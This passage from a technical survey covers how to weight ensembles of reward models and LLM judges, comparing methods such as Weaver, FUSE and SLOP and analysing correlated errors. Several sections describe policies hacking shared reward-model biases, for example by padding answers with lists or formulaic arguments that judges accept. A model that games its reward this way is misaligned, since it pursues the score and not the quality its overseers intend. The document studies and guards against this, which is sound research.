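Suppose two members have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 100 labelled pairs. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{100}+\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}} = 0.061$$

The true gap of 0.10 is about 1.6 standard errors, so the weaker member will score higher about one time in twenty. Separating accuracies of 80% and 78% by two standard errors would take about 3,300 pairs per member. Testing both members on the same pairs usually helps, because a hard set then lowers both scores.

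The problem grows with the number of members. If 33 members all had a true accuracy of 70%, the luckiest would typically score about 79% on 100 validation pairs, and the developer would give it extra weight even though it was no more accurate than the others.

Log-odds weights are especially unreliable when measured accuracy is close to 100%, and a member that is right on all 20 of its test pairs gets an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, and it is approximately proportional to the log-odds when accuracy is near 50%. In both three-member groups above, it leads to the same decisions as the log-odds rule. However, it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding member, because no weight can exceed 0.5.

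Another remedy is to add one to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers before taking the log-odds. A member that gets all 20 pairs right then has a weight of log(21/1), or about 3.0. This formula follows from Bayes' rule if every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before the test.

### Other ways to learn the weights

The simplest alternative is to rank the members by validation accuracy, keep the best few and average their scores. This needs only a rough ranking, but it loses anything the other members could have added, such as the tie-breaking votes in the five-member group.

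Naive Bayes extends the log-odds rule to members that judge one answer at a time, as correct or incorrect. It estimates the share of correct answers each member accepts and the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Suppose a lenient member accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 40% of incorrect ones. Its acceptance adds log(0.95/0.60), or 0.46, to the log-odds that the answer is correct. Its rejection changes them by log(0.05/0.40), or −2.08, more than four times as much. A single accuracy weight would give both verdicts equal strength. Naive Bayes also accounts for the overall share of correct answers, which matters when most answers to a question are wrong.

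Logistic regression fits all the weights at once. With $s_k$ for the score from member k, it models the probability that an answer is correct as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k s_k)}}$$

and chooses the weights and the constant $b$ that best predict the labels. It can use full scores instead of votes, and it doesn't assume that members are independent. If two members are nearly identical, logistic regression can divide one member's weight between them, whereas the log-odds rule and Naive Bayes count the same evidence twice. Estimating the weights jointly takes more labels, however, especially when members are similar.

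### Thirty-three members and few labels

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) compares these methods on a large scale and introduces a new one, Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each test question, and 33 openly available models scored them. Some were reward models, and others were judges, meaning language models prompted to rule an answer correct or incorrect. The ensemble then selected one answer. The questions came from MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), and MMLU and MMLU Pro (broad collections of exam questions).

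The members differed enough for weighting to matter. When each model selected answers alone, the best model's success rate was up to 37.5 points higher than the worst's. Averaging only the best members beat averaging all of them by a mean of 3.6 points. Weights from logistic regression or Naive Bayes beat the plain average by a mean of 7.8 points and a maximum of 11.2.

Those gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the researchers fitted the weights on the correct labels for the test questions. When they used labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. On MATH500, logistic regression then scored 70.5% and Naive Bayes 67.4%, while taking the language model's first answer scored 78.0%, so badly estimated weights were worse than no ensemble. One percent of MATH500 is five questions, with 500 labelled answers in total. Answers to the same question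 have a lot in common, so these labels provide little information about how the members would do on other questions.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Because labels are scarce, Weaver estimates each member's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Shapley and Grofman had already noted that, under reasonable assumptions, a voter's rate of agreement with the majority approximates its log-odds weight well.

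The simplest case shows why this can work. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each member is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. Two members agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Members with accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 agree on 66%, 62% and 56% of answers, depending on the pair. These three rates are enough to recover the accuracies. For the best member,

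$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1} = \frac{0.32\times0.24}{0.12} = 0.64$$

which gives $p_1 = 0.90$. Accuracies of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35 would produce the same rates of agreement, so the method also has to assume that most members do better than chance.

It also assumes that members are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. Correlated errors break this assumption. If the two weaker members shared enough mistakes to agree on 80% of answers, the same calculation would rate the three members at 68%, 95% and 84%, giving the best member the lowest rating.

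Weaver applies the idea in five steps:

1. Rescale each member's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Turn the scores into votes for or against each answer. Labels for about 1% of the questions set the threshold and provide an estimate of how many answers are correct.
3. Drop members that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, this removes any member whose acceptance rate is outside that range.
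4. Find the accuracy rates that best reproduce how often each member accepts an answer and how often each pair of members agrees. As in Naive Bayes, each member has one rate for correct answers and another for incorrect ones.
5. Combine the votes by Naive Bayes and select the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

The preparation was important. Removing members at both extremes (step 3) raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Weaver also depends on a small number of labels. In another comparison, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 79.0%, while thresholds based on 1% of the labels gave 84.5% and those based on 5% gave 87.5%.

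In the main results, Weaver selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average. The language model's first answer was correct 68.4% of the time, and choosing the most common final answer among the 100 answers gave 72.2%. At least one of the 100 was correct for 91.9% of questions, so no selection method could score higher than that. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7% with a single answer. Running 33 models on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a small model to imitate the ensemble.

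A plain average of ten reward models, chosen for their rank on a general leaderboard, reached 69.1%. Weaver's large lead over that average can't be credited to its weights alone, because the two ensembles have different members. A fairer test of the weights is to compare Weaver with a plain average of its own members.

### Doing without labels

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on Weaver's data and reported several errors in Weaver's published results. In the rerun, which used labels for 5% of the questions, Weaver scored 66.4% on GPQA instead of 72.1%. That puts its average over the four test sets at 86.2%, slightly below o3-mini. A plain average of all the members reached 83.0% on the same four sets, so Weaver's estimated weights added about 3 points.

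FUSE uses no labels. It estimates members' accuracy from how their votes vary together, in threes as well as in pairs, and the three-way information also gives the share of answers that are correct. The accuracy estimates require any three members' votes to be independent once we know whether the answer is correct, which is a weaker condition than Weaver's requirement that all members be independent at once.

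Lee and colleagues also found a way to check this condition without labels. If it holds, the three-way covariance of members i, j and k, divided by the covariance of i and j, depends only on k, not on which members serve as i and j. FUSE chooses each member's voting threshold to make these ratios as nearly equal as possible. Unequal ratios show that the condition fails, but equal ones don't prove that it holds.

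FUSE then uses every group of three members to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and averages these estimates. The averages serve as provisional labels for a logistic regression on the original scores, and the regression makes the final selection. This extra care appears worthwhile, since an older method that relies on full independence did worse than the plain average in 7 of 10 tests on the same data.

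The averages below cover five test sets, one of which is a harder subset of GPQA. The two columns of results are for answers written by a large and a small Llama model.

| Method | Questions with labels | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | none | 63.1% | 43.4% |
| Plain average of all members | none | 77.9% | 60.1% |
| FUSE | none | 81.9% | 64.4% |
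| Weaver | 5% | 81.8% | 64.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 82.7% | 60.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 5% | 79.4% | 59.9% |
| At least one correct answer | – | 88.6% | 96.9% |

FUSE and Weaver are nearly tied, both about 4 points better than the plain average. Ordinary logistic regression did best on the large model's answers, with 25 labelled questions (5% of MATH500). On the small model's answers, it barely improved on the plain average. Every method missed most of the possible gain there. Nearly every question had at least one correct answer among its 100, but the ensembles often failed to select it.

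Labels can lower accuracy if they come from the wrong kind of question. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the five test sets and gave Weaver labels only for some of the GPQA questions. On the small model's answers, Weaver scored 58.4%, against 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE. Even with labels from all five sets, Weaver was 2.9 points behind the plain average. A member's accuracy may differ between science and mathematics, so a single weight can be wrong for both. FUSE can avoid this by estimating separate weights for every question.

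When members are equally accurate and independent, the log-odds rule gives them equal weights, so estimating the weights can only add noise. Lee and colleagues tested a case close to this, with nine models judging answers to 123 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The plain average and FUSE both reached 63.8%, ahead of Weaver at 62.1%, logistic regression at 60.2% and Naive Bayes at 59.1%. Weighting also can't make up for members when the questions are too hard for them to judge well. Picking one of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random gave 52.1% on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. The plain average of seven models gave 51.4%, and FUSE gave 54.3%.

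### Testing members on the answers they select

Accuracy on stored pairs can be a poor predictor of how well a reward model works when an ensemble selects the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that 1% of a language model's answers contain a flaw that makes one reward model score them above all others. Only about 2% of random test pairs include such an answer, so the reward model can still have a validation accuracy of 98%. But a group of 100 answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed answer, and best-of-n selection using this reward model's scores will then always pick a flawed one. The log-odds rule would give this reward model a weight of 3.9, enough to outweigh four independent members with 70% accuracy.

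A developer can instead choose the weights that produce the best selected answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this with a few hundred calibration questions. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, a weighted sum of scores whose weights can have any size or sign. For each question, a language model writes a group of answers. Every member scores them, and a trusted measure, such as a check against the known solution, gives each answer its true quality $g_j$. The probability of selecting answer j is

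$$q_j = \frac{e^{\sum_k w_k s_{kj}}}{\sum_i e^{\sum_k w_k s_{ki}}}$$

where $s_{kj}$ is member k's score for it. (The full formula includes a correction for the model that wrote the answers.) The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and adjusts them step by step to raise the expected true quality of the selected answer, $\sum_j q_j g_j$, averaged over the questions. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit.

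The effect of a small change in one weight is easy to work out. For a single question, leaving out the penalty, it is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_k}\sum_j q_j g_j = \text{Cov}_q(s_k, g)$$

This is the covariance between member k's scores and true quality, with each answer counted in proportion to its probability of selection. A member gains weight only if its scores tend to rise with true quality among the answers the ensemble is likely to select. For the flawed reward model, the covariance may be positive at first. As the model's weight grows, the answers it overrates become more likely to be selected, the covariance turns negative, and the weight stops rising. This happens only if the calibration answers include enough examples of the flaw.

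Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 200 questions for tuning the weights and 1,119 for testing. The members were four small language models, and each one's score was the average log-probability it assigned to the tokens of an answer. Each model took a turn at writing the answers. The results below are averages over groups of 20 to 200 answers:

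| Model writing the answers | One answer, no selection | Best simple method | Tuned weights | Weights from covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 83.7% |

The "best simple method" selects answers by a single member's scores or by the plain sum of the members' scores, whichever did best. Tuned weights beat it by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and made no real difference for Phi-3.5, the strongest.

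The last column replaces the step-by-step tuning with a formula, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The vector $\mu$ lists each member's average lead, meaning how much higher it scores a correct answer than an incorrect one, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of these leads. If members are uncorrelated, each weight is the member's average lead divided by the variance of its lead, so members with larger, more consistent leads get more weight. The formula's results were close to those of the tuned weights for three of the models. For Gemma it did no better than taking one answer without selection, probably because some members' scores were so similar that small errors in $\Sigma$ caused large errors in the weights.

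Some of the tuned weights are negative. In another experiment, on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired a model that reads images and text with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When they set that accuracy below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing on these questions, the artificial model's best weight became negative because the answer it favoured was usually wrong. The negative weight improves selection from a fixed set of answers, but it would be risky in training. It would reward the policy for lowering that member's score, which helps only as long as the member stays wrong in the same way.

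Tuning on selected answers also takes more labels than testing on pairs. Using 200 questions with 200 answers each means grading 40,000 answers with the trusted measure. This is easy when a program can compare a number with the known solution, but it would be very expensive if people had to judge factual accuracy or helpfulness. To reduce the expense, people could label only the answers that the current ensemble ranks highest, where its mistakes matter most.

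Weaver, FUSE and SLOP selected from answers that a fixed language model had written, and none trained a policy on the combined score. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers change during training, so the developer would have to keep labeling new answers and refitting the weights.

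## Errors that the members share

The log-odds rule treats each member's vote as independent evidence. But reward models often learn from similar text and human comparisons, so they tend to misjudge the same answers. If every member overrates an answer by one point, any weighted average of their scores also overrates it by one point.

### The effective number of members

Suppose J members score the same quality on the same scale. Each member's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors is made up of J variances of $\sigma^2$ and J(J−1) covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

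$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/J$. The ensemble therefore does as well as a smaller number of independent members, its effective number:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s. For nine members with an average error correlation of 0.44, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, so averaging the nine reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones. The typical error falls by 29%, compared with 67% for nine independent members.

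| Average error correlation | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members | 33 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 33.0 | no limit |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number of members can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many a developer adds. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.44$, going from 5 members to 33 adds less than 0.4 of an effective member. Keeping 5 members and lowering the correlation to 0.20 adds almost one.

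### Nine judges worth about two

The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine language models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers to a prompt. For the first three datasets, 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

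Kohli recorded each judge's verdicts as right or wrong and calculated the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The table gives the averages, along with the accuracy of several ways of combining the verdicts:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
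| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

For the last row, Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items, but drew their votes independently. On MNLI, a majority of such judges would be right 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real majority. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine real judges gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

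Some of these errors may be in the labels rather than the judgments. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. When a label is debatable, good judges can all appear to be wrong. Debatable labels can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was highest on RewardBench, whose correct answers don't depend on a vote among annotators.

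Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

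### Why weighting the judges changed so little

Accuracy weighting could change very few results on MNLI. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, and Kohli based the weights directly on accuracy. If the weights are proportional to accuracy, the five least accurate judges have a combined weight of 3.30 and the four most accurate have 2.78. A smaller group of judges can then never outvote a larger one, so the weights can only break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items.

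On SNLI, the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 points. Relying on one judge is itself a weighting scheme, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges. Kohli identified the best judge on the same items used to score it, which exaggerates the gap, but with 1,000 items luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Log-odds weights, which favour an outstanding member more strongly, might have closed part of the gap.

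Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates judges' reliability without correct labels. It describes each judge by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label. The method has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional label.
2. Estimate every judge's confusion matrix by comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
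4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

If $\pi_c$ is the overall share of items with true label c, and $\theta_m(v \mid c)$ is the probability that judge m gives verdict v on such an item, the third step uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(y_i = c \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto \pi_c \prod_m \theta_m(v_{im} \mid c)$$

The method suits judges with different systematic biases, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). For example, it can learn that one judge reports contradictions too readily. However, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the method, like Naive Bayes, assumes the judges are independent given the true label.

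Shared errors can badly mislead a method that starts with majority-vote labels and uses them to estimate each judge's accuracy. Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions. Three always vote alike and are right 70% of the time, while the other two are each right 80% of the time, independently of everyone else. The three always form the majority, so their votes become the provisional labels. Measured against those labels, the three appear to be 100% accurate and the other two 62%. Repeating the estimate doesn't correct this, and the final labels are right 70% of the time. A developer who knew the true accuracies and that the three were copies would count them as one judge and be right 86.4% of the time.

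Kohli also tried to correct for such duplication by giving less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of the others. This weighting scored 1.4 points higher than the majority vote on RewardBench but 2.5 points lower on AlphaNLI. The method has to estimate 36 correlations from labelled items, which makes its weights unstable.

### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab separate the part of an ensemble's error that survives averaging from the part that shows up as disagreement. In the simplest version, member j's score for an answer is

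$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error common to all members, and $u_j$ is the member's own error. If these errors are independent of each other, then

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where $D$, the disagreement, is the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The common error affects only the first quantity. More members reduce the effect of individual errors but leave $\text{Var}(c)$ untouched.

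Suppose two ensembles each have nine members, and every member's error has a variance of 1. In the first ensemble, 0.9 of this variance is shared, so the error of its mean prediction has a variance of 0.91 and the average disagreement is 0.09. In the second, only 0.1 is shared, so the error of its mean prediction has a variance of 0.20 and the average disagreement is 0.80. The second ensemble's members disagree nine times as much, but their mean prediction is far more accurate. This may be one reason Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and error.

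No analysis of the scores alone can measure the shared error, and the proof takes only a few lines. Choose any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the answers to a prompt, such as one that is positive for answers written as lists and negative for the rest. Define a different true quality and a different shared error:

$$q' = q + h, \qquad c' = c - h$$

Then $q' + c' + u_j = q + c + u_j = r_j$ for every member. The members may score lists higher because lists are better, or because every member overrates lists that are no better. The scores are the same in both cases, and so are their averages, disagreements and rates of agreement. Weaver and FUSE can infer accuracy from agreement only because they assume a degree of independence that rules out the second case. For the same reason, lowering a member's weight when it disagrees with the rest can't correct an error that all the members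 share. If only one member avoids the error, this may leave that member with little or no influence.

A developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or known solutions, but that evidence also has errors. If a developer uses one stronger judge as the standard, any mistake by that judge makes every member appear wrong by the same amount, which looks like an error that the members share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but measuring it against one noisy standard gave 1.626. Comparing the errors measured against two standards gave 0.623.

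The correction works only if the two standards make independent errors, and good standards are hard to find for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models they had kept out of the ensemble, and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### How search exploits the remaining error

Best-of-n selection favours answers that the ensemble overrates, so even a modest shared error can matter. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect. Let K be the number of answers and $v$ the variance of the mean error, and suppose that the errors follow a bell curve or have no heavier tails than one. Leaving out any constant error that applies to every answer to the prompt, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the selected answer is at most

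$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice the limit on overrating. With K = 32 and an error variance of 1 for each member, that limit is 2.63 points for one member, 1.87 for nine members whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, and 0.88 for nine members with independent errors.

Since $v = \sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, an ensemble can search $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ answers before it reaches the limit that a single member has at $K$. For $K = 32$, that is 1,024 answers if $J_{\text{eff}} = 2$, and it would be about 35 trillion if $J_{\text{eff}} = 9$.

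These are worst-case limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. In simulations with bell-curve errors, the average overrating never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. However, the formula can give limits that are too low if a few rare answers receive extremely inflated scores. It covers a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search. A policy in training can violate this condition by moving toward answers that the reward models score inaccurately.

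Afrin and Shihab also tested six rules for selecting answers with five real reward models from three model families. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question from the GSM8K mathematics set, and each rule selected one. Three of the rules were the mean, the minimum and the mean with a penalty for disagreement. The fourth used the single member that had done best on separate questions. The fifth used non-negative weights chosen to minimise the variance of the combined error. The sixth was CARE, a published method that is meant to separate quality from other influences that judges share.

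On 120 test questions, the mean selected 12 correct answers. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and the variance-minimising weights each selected 13, CARE selected 11, and the best single member selected 9. None of the rules was clearly better or worse than the mean. Using five members did help, because their mean selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single member did on average.

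The test was too small to show that weighting doesn't work. It covered one task, and the language model solved only 3% of the items. For 76 of the 120 test questions, none of the 32 answers was correct, so no rule could have picked a correct one. The variance-minimising weights' advantage over the mean had a 95% interval of −1.7 to 4.2 points, which includes gains as large as those Weaver and FUSE achieved over a plain average.

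### What different pretraining can fix

One way to make members less alike is to start from different pretrained models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds to make five reward models. At each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

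The reward models differed much more in which answers they selected. Given 16 summaries of the same text, two of the largest models chose the same one 57% of the time if they had a common pretrained model and 40% of the time otherwise. Ensembles of five with different pretraining also selected better answers. The figures below are the shares of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original policy:

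| Largest reward models, averaged scores | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The aggregation rule mattered less. For summaries, the mean, the median, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement gave between 88.3% and 90.0% when the members had different pretraining, and the mean did best.

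In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to give helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human comparison data. A policy trained to write good summaries made them twice as long and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement could prevent them. They suggest that when answers move far from the training data, the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

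*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, December 2026) proves a theorem about averaging n reward models from independent repetitions of the same training process. The theorem compares a policy optimized on that average with one optimized on the average of infinitely many such models. The gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding members therefore leads toward the policy that is optimal for the infinite average. This is the right policy if the infinite average equals the true reward, but if the training process gives every member the same bias, it is the policy that is optimal for the biased reward.

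The harm from a shared bias depends strongly on how far the policy may drift from its starting point. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Suppose 8% of the starting policy's answers are lists, lists are no better than other answers, and every reward model gives them an extra 0.5 points. The share of lists rises to 19% when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and to 93% when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Adding more members with the same bias changes neither figure.

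The theorem is little help in deciding how many members are enough, because it includes a constant that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is almost 5 billion.

Shared errors also explain why, in a training run in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the average score from four judges kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell. One judge was the policy itself, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability that the judges gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy improved at first but fell once the policy rediscovered formulaic arguments that most of the judges accepted. In an earlier run with a single judge, typical phrases included "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

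Outside evidence was more effective. In runs with a single judge, the researchers included the true answer in the judge's prompt for some questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the evaluations and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%.

### When weights are worth estimating

Weaver's weights added about 3 points to a plain average, whereas accuracy weights added almost nothing in Kohli's tests. An example with two members helps to explain the difference. If their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the weight on the first member that minimises the variance of the combined error is

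$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

and the second member gets the rest. The table shows the variance of the error for equally and unequally accurate members:

| Standard deviations | Correlation | Better member alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
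| 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.94 |

Equally accurate members should have equal weights whether or not their errors are correlated. When accuracy differs, the best weights work better than equal ones, but if errors are correlated, the weighted combination is only slightly better than the stronger member alone. Weighting a whole ensemble is therefore most worthwhile when members differ widely in accuracy and make fairly independent errors.

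*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) supports this with a simulation of six independent judges, in which learned weights clearly beat a majority vote whenever the judges' accuracies differed. Weaver's members also differed widely in accuracy, but Kohli's judges were within 7.4 points of each other on MNLI and made many of the same mistakes.

Economists have found something similar when they combine forecasts. As *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts, Stock and Watson reported in 2004 that the best combinations often adjusted their weights to the data very little or not at all. In theory, the optimal weights can't do worse than equal ones, but forecasters have to estimate them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that the estimates can be so noisy that they are further from the true optimum than equal weights.

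*Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews research showing that the possible gain is often too small to make up for this noise. The number of variances and covariances needed to account for every correlation also grows quickly, from 15 for five members to 561 for 33. Economic conditions change too, so weights that suited past data may not suit future forecasts. A similar problem arises with reward models when the policy starts to write different answers during training.

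## Changing a member's weight when it leaves the consensus

Accuracy weights can go out of date as training changes the policy's answers. Suppose three members have validation accuracies of 90%, 70% and 65%. The log-odds rule then always follows the first member. If the policy drifts to answers that this member judges correctly only 60% of the time, the ensemble's accuracy also falls to 60%, while a simple majority would be right 71.9% of the time.

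The policy tends to drift toward answers that the member with the largest weight overrates, because that member's errors raise the reward most. More data collected before training may not help. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the starting policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers.

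An ensemble can lower a member's weight during training when that member's scores move away from those of the other members. This requires no new labels.

### A weight based on distance from the median

A basic version of the rule has six steps for each batch of answers:

1. Standardize each member's scores, which gives $z_k$ for member k.
2. Take the median $m$ of the members' scores for each answer.
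3. Measure each member's distance from it, $d_k = |z_k - m|$, and average this over the batch.
4. Convert the distances to target weights, $q_k = e^{-d_k/\tau} / \sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}$.
5. Move the current weights part of the way toward the targets, $w_k \leftarrow (1-\eta)w_k + \eta q_k$.
6. Raise any weight below a chosen minimum, such as 0.05, and rescale the others so that the total is one.

The reward is $\sum_k w_k z_k$. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply disagreement reduces a member's target weight. At $\tau = 0.5$, every extra half point of distance divides that weight by 2.7.

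To see what the formula does, apply it to a single answer, without smoothing or a minimum weight. Five members give the answer standardized scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.25 and 2.0. The median is 0.25, and the last member is 1.75 away from it, so its weight before normalization is $e^{-3.5}$, or 0.03. The others have between 0.74 and 1. The last member ends up with less than 1% of the total weight. The table also shows what happens if its score is −2.0 instead:

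| Aggregation rule | Last score is 2.0 | Last score is −2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| Distance from the median, τ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | −2.00 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.31 | −0.62 |

If the 2.0 is a mistake, the distance rule works well. The mean would more than double the answer's reward, and Coste and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit one faulty member this way even when the others are all accurate. But if the −2.0 comes from the only member that detected a dangerous drug dose, the distance rule gives the answer 0.21, about what it would have received if no member had detected the dose.

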